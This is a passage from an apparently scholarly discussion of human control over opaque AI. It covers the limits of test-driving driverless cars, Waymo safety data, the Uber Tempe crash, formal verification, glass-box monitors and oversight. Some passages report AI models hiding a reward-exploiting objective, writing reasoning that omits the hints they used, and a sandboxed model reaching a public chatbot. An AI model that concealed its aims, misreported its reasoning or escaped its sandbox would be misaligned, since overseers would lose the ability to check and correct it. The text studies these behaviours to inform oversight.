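Testing can't prove that a system meets the tracking condition, because a test covers only the circumstances that somebody tried. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reliability above some threshold, since they care about how a system responds rather than what goes on inside it. They expect the standard to vary, so that a robot in healthcare, for example, should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop.

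Once somebody has set a threshold, testers can work out how much evidence they need. Suppose that a driverless car has a probability F of being involved in a death in any one mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ

Testers who observe n death-free miles can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of F that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value is the one for which (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

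n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is very nearly −F. Read the other way, n clean miles put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars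 safe by test-driving them before release.

Injury rates are easier to check, because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths. By the same formula, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

The arithmetic also applies to a single wrongly learned rule. If a car mishandles a kind of scene that turns up once in 20 million miles, a test of 20 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of never including that scene. Once released, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year will encounter it about ten times a year.

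### 270 million driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June. It calculated that they had been in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse, regardless of fault.

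That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't show that the cars have passed the test, because Waymo's announcement combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate count of deaths. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Through March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark, a reduction of 94 per cent. These figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 50 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but a fleet whose true average was above 9 would very rarely have had so few. Even 9 would be 82 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, if the benchmark is right.

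Other methods give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily injury claims 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. This comparison doesn't measure how often the cars crash, but it is consistent with an earlier finding, from 56.7 million Waymo miles, that collisions between vehicles at intersections had fallen most.

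Waymo or its partners produced much of this research. According to Quartz (2026), it has been peer reviewed, but the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Even so, this evidence is about as good as evidence on an opaque system can be, and far better than anyone could have had in 2016.

The company could collect this evidence only by putting the cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) saw a case for doing so, since cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash might turn the public against the industry. This is awkward for premise 4, because people could check the system properly only after they had started to rely on it.

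### Which car the evidence is about

The formula treats every mile as a trial of the same car in the same conditions, but Waymo changes its software, adds cities, and is moving to a new vehicle and a sixth generation of its driving system. If only some of the miles resemble the case in question, the bound becomes much looser. The table also assumes, for the sake of the arithmetic, that nobody died in these miles.

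| Miles that count | Distance | Highest death rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All five cities, to June 2026 | 270 million | 1.1 |
| Phoenix, to March 2026 | 80.6 million | 3.7 |
| All five cities, April to June 2026 | about 50 million | 6 |
| Atlanta, to March 2026 | 5.4 million | 56 |

Someone relying only on data from the most recent quarter could not rule out a death rate five times that of human drivers, and the miles driven in Atlanta provide almost no evidence about the death rate there. The company also plans to open in Denver, where it snows, and in London, where people drive on the left.

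Miles driven before the latest update should still count as evidence, since most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged. They could be given partial weight, as actuaries do with older or less similar experience, calling the weight its "credibility". But setting that weight requires someone to judge how similar the old system is to the new one. This is hard for a learned component because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, as it did in the language model that became hostile after training on insecure code.

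The miles are also not independent of each other. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the others may too, whereas human drivers across a city seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Thubron notes in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, and clusters of them sat without moving.

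### What crash counts leave out

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, so the federal road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

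A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so these violations hardly affect the injury figures. The chance that a child will step out is still a very clear moral reason to stop. A low crash rate is evidence of good results, but tracking also requires the car to respond to the right reasons, and here it apparently failed to do so on the same roads where it achieved the low crash rate. Similarly, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites.

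Another of the Austin incidents had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car that did stop for a bus on 12 January. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Testing the network alone would not have revealed this mistake, because a person made it.

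Eleven days later a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from 17 miles an hour to 6, and the child had only minor injuries. Thubron reports Waymo's claim, based on a peer-reviewed model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. A claim about what would have happened is the right sort for the tracking condition, but the comparison seems to take the approach speed as given, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

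Testers can stage such school bus scenes instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. They can run each scene with and without the flashing lights or the child, and see whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. This tests tracking much more directly than counting miles does, but only for situations that someone has thought to stage.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

When a self-driving car swerves and kills a pedestrian, the family wants to know why it swerved, and a crash rate does little to explain that. Engineers also need to know why so they can prevent it from happening again. A taxpayer under investigation needs to know which fact to dispute. For such reasons, Luciano Floridi and colleagues included "explicability" among the five principles of *AI4People* (2018), a framework for the ethics of AI. Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible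 for the way it works.

Value sensitive design treats explainability as a value like any other, so designers have to specify it. Kroll (2018) complains in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people who demand explanations often don't say who should learn what from them. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator might need a log of what the sensors recorded and which options the car rejected, while a passenger might need only a warning that its sensors work poorly in fog.

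Explanations can help people recognize when they shouldn't trust a system. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) purposely trained the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow badly. They showed its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each photograph had determined the answer, only three still trusted it.

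*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how much weight the model gave to each feature, and others saw only its estimate. People who could see the weights of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But when a model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information to look at.

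Language models add a difficulty because they can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions and a model's answers. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

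The experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it exposes something the reader can recognise as wrong. For example, anybody can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Readers can also check a cited source outside the model or notice a contradiction on the page. A plausible paragraph with no source or visible contradiction doesn't give them that opportunity, and a list of correct weights may only distract them from a detail such as the three bathrooms. The study participants had little at stake, so people responsible for a car might read more carefully, although they might read less carefully if they had several hundred explanations to review each day.

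### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to examine a network's internal workings directly instead of relying on its explanations of itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and the network combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its response described the carry-the-one method taught in schools, which is a correct way to add but not the one the network had used.

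In early 2025, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tools may have improved since then, but part of the problem for premise 4 is coverage, because people who read one of the network's calculations correctly still don't know what it will do in the next.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), comes closest to directly testing whether people can check an opaque system. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is more encouraging for companies that have such access than for outsiders who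 don't. The result also somewhat overstates how well auditors would do in practice, because every team knew there was something to find, unlike anyone at the tax office.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning, but it may not be a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and examined the cases where a model had evidently used one. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

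In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. Written reasoning was never a perfect record, but for many agents it is the easiest way to check them, and it can evidently deteriorate from one model to the next. A company that took explainability seriously as a design value could set a minimum standard for monitorable reasoning and refuse to release a model that fell below it, though a competitor might not do the same.

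### Is opacity a fact or a choice?

Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the hopeful paper on vehicles with Umbrello, is more pessimistic in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020). He argues that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete account of a network with billions of weights would have to include those weights, so any account short enough to follow leaves most of them out and is partly inaccurate.

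He had also argued in 2017 that verification has limits in principle. Anyone who checks a proof or a program relies on a verifier, whether a mathematician or another program, and that verifier may be mistaken. A second verifier can check the first, but then the second needs checking too. And if a system keeps learning, a check applies only to the version that was checked.

These arguments conflict with the vehicle paper less than they seem to, because its worked solution excludes built-in learning. But the arguments set a standard that nothing meets. Engineers accept bridges based on calculations that other fallible engineers have checked, and no driver can fully explain what her neurons did before she braked. The tracing condition requires an understanding of a system's capabilities and effects, which may be much simpler than the system itself. Yampolskiy's point about learning is harder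 to answer because it is a stronger form of the software update problem.

Kroll takes nearly the opposite view. He calls the idea of a wholly inscrutable system a category error. People build every system for a purpose, choose its data, and decide it is good enough to use. They must have had reasons for that decision, which others can examine even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. Investigators should therefore ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they know the system does what it should.

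Such questions reveal something about how a system was meant to work. Kroll also suggests measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. ProPublica audited COMPAS, the software that scores defendants' risk, in this way. Kroll concedes that audits cannot guarantee to uncover a system's mechanism. But he thinks a company's ignorance is malpractice if it applies a learning algorithm to data without asking what the result should capture.

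In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, because clothes correlate with income. Kroll says that a competent review should reject the model even if the pattern is strong, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and an applicant could borrow a suit. A reviewer can see this without a theory of neural networks, as long as they know that the model bases its predictions on clothes.

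Opacity can take away that last piece of knowledge. The tax network had no input labelled "immigrant", and a reviewer who checked its inputs one by one would have found nothing as silly as clothes. Kroll would probably say that the department should have measured the outcomes. He would be right, but measuring outcomes is a form of testing and has the same limits. He also assumes that a system has a definite purpose against which people can validate it, which is more or less true of a car but not of a language model that both answers letters and writes software.

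Still, he is right about much of the opacity people encounter. The auditors who failed to find the hidden objective lacked access that somebody could have given them. Waymo could publish the number of deaths beside the number of serious injuries. His standard is also a sensible way to assign responsibility. If a maker releases a car without adequate grounds for thinking it safe, the maker is at fault for releasing it, even if nobody can explain the swerve.

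How well people need to understand a system depends on what they want to do with it. Emanuele Ratti makes this point about scientists in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A biologist who wants to know how a cancer works learns little from an opaque model, because she cannot match its internal relations to genes and processes. If she only wants to sort tumours into types, she can compare its answers with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the opacity does much less harm. Ratti also points out that the model is only one part of the system. Scientists still choose the data and decide which errors matter most, and they can examine those choices. He treats control as a matter of degree and concludes that it will remain partial.

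On this account, one half of premise 4 can hold without the other, much as tumours can be sorted without being explained. Waymo can establish how often its cars injure people without explaining any single manoeuvre. That may often be enough for answering in the tracing sense. A maker could say that it knew roughly how often its cars would make a fatal mistake and on what kinds of road, and could defend its decision to sell them. Drug companies answer for side effects in this way, sometimes without knowing how the drug works. But if the network is opaque, people may be unable to explain why a particular car left the road on a particular evening.

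Ratti also warns that scientists who use opaque models may drift towards questions that need only prediction, because the models are good at prediction and bad at explanation. A regulator could similarly accept crash rates because they are what companies can supply, and gradually stop asking about reasons.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues that the general demand for explanations is a mistake. He thinks a decision needs explaining only if it can do serious harm, whoever or whatever makes it, so a harmless film recommendation needs no explanation. For potentially harmful decisions, an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, so that they can tell a good reason from a bad one. The catch, he says, is that if they know this, they could write the considerations down as ordinary rules and would not need machine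 learning.

The catch is slightly too simple, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones, as the students did when they saw the snow. No engineer can list the visual features that make something a pedestrian, but most could see that a detector shouldn't rely on shoes. Robbins is right about part of the driving task, though. Everybody knows that a car should stay off the pavement, and any programmer can write that rule, so a carmaker that leaves it for a network to learn makes it harder to check for no obvious benefit.

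## Limiting what the opaque component may decide

A carmaker that writes the pavement rule by hand takes one decision away from the network. Several proposals build on this idea. Their supporters accept that nobody can fully interpret a learned component, so they try to keep control by limiting how much depends on it.

### A driver made of rules

The main parts of the vehicle design in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* are an agent that chooses what the car should do, such as joining a convoy or slowing down, and separate controllers that carry out the choice by working the steering, throttle and brakes. The agent follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which "beliefs" are stored statements about its surroundings, "desires" are goals, and "intentions" are the tasks it is carrying out. Programmers write plans that determine what the agent does when it holds certain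 beliefs and goals. An engineer who wants to know why the car changed lane can look up which beliefs triggered which plan.

Umbrello and Yampolskiy rely on agents that computer scientists had already programmed and verified, and did not build such a car themselves. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) presents one such agent for vehicles in a platoon. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement. A human driver steers into the gap, automatic speed control closes up on the vehicle in front, and automatic steering takes over once the distance is below 20 metres.

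Kamali and colleagues proved that a vehicle which never believes it has received the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. They used a model checker, a program that works through every path the agent's code can take, with every combination of incoming beliefs and messages. The check took about 12 hours. Unlike a test drive, it covers every situation that the agent's inputs can represent. It also runs on the code that drives the simulated vehicles, not on a simplified copy that might differ from it.

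The model checker was too slow for a whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues built a simpler model by hand, with a leader and three followers, and proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They assumed that vehicles always adjust their spacing in time and that the leader handles one request at a time. They also left the procedures for late messages out of the agent's code, because the model checker could not verify anything when they were included. A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), adds the vehicles' positions to the proofs, but this is feasible only as long as engineers can simplify the components suitably.

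In the platooning study, Kamali and colleagues did not verify the controllers that steer and brake, but left them to standard control engineering. Umbrello and Yampolskiy call the verified part of their design "controller-code", which is easy to misread because the proofs concern the agent that sends commands to the controllers.

### Proofs about beliefs

Engineers usually state that a system is safe by writing

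□ ¬bad

where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". To prove this about a car, they would need an accurate model of the road, the weather and everyone else in traffic. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider a complete proof of that kind impossible. They prove

□ B ¬bad

instead, where B means "the agent believes that". An agent that satisfies this formula never knowingly chooses something unsafe, but it may still do so by mistake. Dennis and colleagues are open about this and say that their guarantees concern the system's decisions, not its effects on the world.

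One of their examples is a cruise-control agent, which they proved accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The agent can receive four beliefs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations at any moment, and the check includes odd ones, such as the driver braking and accelerating at once. But the proof assumes that something outside the agent correctly calculates whether the distance is safe. This was reasonable in their simulation, because the belief came from a formula that other researchers had already proved would prevent collisions.

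In the platoon, the most important belief is that a message has arrived, which a computer can establish with near certainty. On a city street, the most important belief is often that somebody is about to step off the kerb. Engineers have no formula for deriving that belief, so they use a learned component.

### A correct rule and a missed pedestrian

Suppose that engineers give a city car the rule "if a pedestrian is believed present, brake" and prove that the agent always follows it:

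□ (B pedestrian → brake)

The belief comes from a neural network that processes camera images. Suppose this network fails to register 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in time for the car to stop. In 10,000 encounters where the car ought to brake, it brakes for 9,990 people and drives on towards the other 10. The proof holds in all 10,000 cases. When the network misses somebody, the agent has no belief that a pedestrian is present, so it obeys the rule by driving on.

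A second detector might save those ten people, though a longer proof would not. Engineers could add one that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and have the car brake if either detector reports a pedestrian. If the lidar detector also misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians, and its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, the car misses 0.001 × 0.001, or one pedestrian in a million. But the same people may be hard for both to detect. If the lidar detector misses half of the people the camera misses, the car still drives on towards 5 in 10,000. A second detector also adds false alarms, which reopens the dispute over the braking threshold.

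Even so, the design lets engineers who trust the proof concentrate on how often the network misses people. They can measure that on recordings in which humans have marked every pedestrian. This is easier than measuring whether a car drives well, though it has the usual limits of testing.

### Where the learning went

Umbrello and Yampolskiy's concession that their design rules out built-in learning is hard to square with the rest of their paper. They want to make transparent what they call decision matrix algorithms, which rank the relationships in the data that a car uses to decide whether to accelerate, brake or swerve. Their leading example is AdaBoost, which combines many small classifiers. Such models learn from training data, and the paper describes how designers choose that data.

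They may mean only that the car does not continue learning after it leaves the factory. In that case the design can include AdaBoost, but a proof about the agent's plans does not show whether AdaBoost's hundreds of weighted votes add up to a sensible decision. Or they may mean that programmers write all the decision rules by hand. Then the proofs apply, but AdaBoost has no place in the part that decides. Their case for human control depends on the second reading.

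The paper's suggestions for future research include the case of a pedestrian who waves the car on. This is a good test of the design because recognising a wave requires a learned component. Even if the agent's plan for responding to a wave were faultless, that component could mistake a man swatting a wasp for someone waving and trigger the plan.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

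| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
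| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving steadily across the road. It generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Its designers had also given it no way to assume that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk.

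With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed the software to wait one second before braking in such emergencies. After that second, a collision was unavoidable, so the software sounded an alarm and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate management of safety risks among the contributing factors.

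The rule about braking for believed pedestrians would not have protected Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In that respect the crash resembles the worked example, but much of what went wrong came from design decisions that people had made and could have reviewed. Judging by the speeds in the NTSB's report, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. It could have stopped in a little over 40 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. Even with that wrong classification, the car could have stopped in time if the software had kept the record of her movements.

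People can inspect explicit rules, but they find a fault only if they think of the situation that exposes it. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

The readable parts of the software let investigators establish which label it had assigned at each moment and why it did not brake. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for jaywalkers. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew the crash in detail when it made this claim, but the designers of the hypothetical car on the pavement could not have made such a specific claim about a specific repair.

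### When one network does the driving

Some carmakers have since removed much of this readable layer. In end-to-end driving, one network takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single network. Waymo has kept more structure. In December 2025, it said that it trains its system end to end, but that the system still produces a readable list of nearby road users and that a separate layer checks each planned path. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't tell exactly how much hand-written code remains in either system.

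An end-to-end network may well drive better than hand-written rules, since engineers cannot write down everything that a good driver responds to. But it need not contain any entry that means "pedestrian present", so the braking rule has nothing to refer to. Engineers can train the network to report pedestrians as an extra output, but this is weaker than a belief in the platoon agent because the steering need not depend on the report. If such a car had killed Herzberg, investigators might have had the video and the car's path, but little to show how one led to the other.

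People can still impose limits on such a network from outside.

### Confining the machine to a known environment

In robotics, a machine's envelope is the space within which it operates. If a factory fences off a robot arm's envelope, people can stay safe without predicting the arm's next movement. Scott Robbins, the critic of general demands for explanation, recommended a similar approach to opaque AI in 2019, which he calls envelopment. Under this approach, people need not understand the AI's reasoning, but they need to know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries.

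Uber set a rough operating envelope for its test car. Operators could engage the software only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber limited testing to 45 miles an hour and ruled out heavy rain and snow. The crash happened within all of these limits, because mapping a route does not predict when someone will step into the road.

Beside the crash site, decorative brickwork on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. This was a small example of envelopment, and the burden of such changes may fall on pedestrians. The easiest way to make a street safe for a car that cannot anticipate jaywalkers is to keep people off the street. A factory owner can make that choice for the factory floor, but on a public road the people kept off the street are indirect stakeholders,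 and value sensitive design requires designers to find out whether they would accept the restriction.

### Checking inputs and outputs

In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose limiting an AI system's inputs and outputs instead of its internal workings. As in van de Poel's values hierarchy, people first work down from a value to requirements, which here mention only inputs and outputs. They record each step from a norm to a value in the form "X counts as Y in context C", so that others can see and dispute it. A monitor then checks the inputs and outputs against these requirements, which form the "glass box", without needing access to the system inside.

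One example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. To respect privacy, the bank could let the system see only what customers already tell the tax agency. Fairness could mean granting any mortgage whose monthly payments are less than 30 per cent of the customer's expected income. A short program can check both requirements, whether the system uses rules or a neural network.

Limits that ensure fairness between customers are harder to set. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. A bank with many applicants could not apply this rule sensibly. Suppose that customers in one age bracket all ask for the same loan, and that their monthly incomes run from $2,000 to $10,000 in steps of $100. Each customer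 must get the same decision as the one earning $100 more, so the bank must lend to all of them or to none.

The bank could use fixed income bands, but then two customers whose incomes differ by a dollar may get different decisions. It could instead require only that similar customers get similar interest rates, which is easier to satisfy but no longer guarantees equal treatment. Either way, the bank must state its choice in order to use the box, so a customer can object to it.

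Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that a glass box may be too strict or too loose. A cap on mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but if that rate falls to zero, the cap forbids the lender from charging any interest. They also note that some norms take too much time or too many resources to monitor. They had not yet built a glass box for a real system.

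The idea suits the car on the pavement well. A monitor could compare each path the network proposes with a map of the kerbs and brake the car if the path crosses one. Engineers could verify the monitor, and it would have prevented the swerve whatever the cause inside the network. They would have to allow for exceptions, such as making way for an ambulance, and keep the map up to date. But a monitor that enforces "do not hit pedestrians" needs its own learned detector to locate them. A glass box can guarantee a value only where people can detect violations without relying on another opaque component.

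### Leaving the judgements to people

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), Robbins proposes that opaque machines should assign only descriptive labels, such as "man" or "black bag", and not evaluative ones. Evaluative labels can be thick, combining a description with a verdict ("suspicious"), or thin, giving only a verdict ("bad"). Under this proposal, a machine could report that somebody is "loitering" and "solitary", and a human would decide whether that person was suspicious.

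He argues that people who let a machine apply evaluative labels lose control over what counts for or against somebody. If a machine labels a man suspicious because he is black, the harm is unjustified, and people may not know that his race was the reason. A guard who calls the man suspicious can be asked for reasons and held to account for bad ones.

Robbins's own example shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of label. People waiting for a bus or a friend are not usually loitering, however long they stand there. To call somebody a loiterer is to imply that he has no good reason to be there, which is a judgement. Other labels have the same problem, and designers could replace them with plainer reports, as in these invented examples:

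| Label | Judgement that it carries | Plainer report |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering | He has no good reason to be there | He has stood near the door for 20 minutes |
| Aggressive | Her anger is out of place | She is speaking much louder than before |
| High risk of reoffending | This risk is too high | Police rearrested 40 per cent of people with similar records within two years |

Plainer reports help, but a machine can still influence the guard by selecting which facts to report. Suppose a camera system reports how long black visitors have waited and ignores everyone else. Each report is true and contains no evaluative label, but the system directs the guard's suspicion as effectively as such a label would. People would therefore have to control which facts the machine reports, and about whom, as well as the words it uses.

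Descriptive errors can also be fatal. "Vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" are descriptive labels, so Robbins's rule would have allowed the software in Tempe to use them. He points out that people can verify descriptive decisions if they need to. That is possible with a photograph and enough time, but the car in Tempe had less than six seconds.

The proposal works better where a decision can wait and an official has to sign it. The tax department's network recommends which declarations civil servants should investigate. Under Robbins's rule, it could instead describe a declaration, for example by reporting that the exemption claimed is unusually large compared with others at the same income, and a civil servant would decide whether that justified an investigation. The taxpayer would then have a stated reason, which they could dispute with the civil servant.

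### Can these limits hold a language-model agent?

A car has one job, whereas a general-purpose language model may both answer letters and write software. Baum and colleagues' example, an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group, is a fairly modest case.

Dennis and colleagues checked all 16 combinations of inputs to their cruise control, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a message of 100 tokens can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Programmers could instead put a small, verified agent in charge and use the language model only to turn emails into beliefs, such as "a student is asking for a meeting". But the language model might turn some emails into false beliefs, and the verified agent would then apply its rules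 correctly to those false beliefs, like the car that missed ten pedestrians.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) also proposes a readable layer, in the form of a Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors make one another more or less likely. Experts can examine and correct this diagram in ways they cannot with an opaque model. The paper raises the question of who should draw it, settle disagreements among the experts, and validate it before use. It also warns that errors in the diagram can spread unnoticed through the system, and that people may give its orderly records more authority than a language model's bare answer. An applicant could then find it harder to overturn a mistaken refusal because it is well documented.

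Robbins's restriction would rule out most of what the correspondence agent is for. The agent could list who had written and what they wanted, but it could not call anything "urgent" or "worth an hour of her time", which are judgements, or decline a meeting, which is an action. If it only described things, it would be a search tool rather than an agent, though that may be the right choice in some settings.

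Companies try envelopment when they run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when a model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Even a perfect sandbox would not suit the research leader, because her agent has to write to people outside it and can harm them by doing so.

A glass box is more useful to her. A simple monitor could block payments and any emails to people who are not on an approved list. It could also compare how often the agent declines meetings with students and with everyone else. Within days, this might reveal the pattern that no single refusal showed, but only if somebody had thought to count students separately.

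Counting emails will not show whether one discloses unpublished results or misleads its reader. Checking that requires interpreting the text, and the obvious tool is another language model, which may make mistakes like those of the judges that marked models down for explaining CPR. The research leader can limit whom the agent writes to and how often, but to be sure of what it writes, she has to read the emails.

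## Human oversight before, during and after the agent acts

The research leader could keep full control of her correspondence by reading every email before the agent sent it, but then the agent would save her little time. She needs a form of oversight that takes less effort than doing the work herself. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people watch a system, correct it, or set the terms on which it works. Regulators rely on it to provide control that design may not, since an alert person might notice a wrongly learned rule that every test had missed.

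### Four properties of a system under control

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that a team could build for, and apply them to two imagined systems. One is a car that can usually finish a trip by itself, but its driver must watch the road throughout and take over when an alarm sounds. The other scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual appraisals, and it relates applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

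The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add where it ought to drive itself and which moral reasons apply there. For the car, these might include preventing accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. In hiring, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants may care about how they can present themselves. Engineers then have to keep the system inside the domain. They can do this for places and speeds, but the moral boundaries will stay unclear wherever people disagree about them.

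The second property is that the humans and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's limits. The car becomes dangerous if its driver believes the software is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, everyone has to mean the same thing by competence. An employer who takes "teamwork" to mean settling disputes will learn little from software that has come to associate it with smiling.

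The third property concerns what the humans can do about a problem. Borrowing from earlier work on human-machine systems, the paper asks for

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

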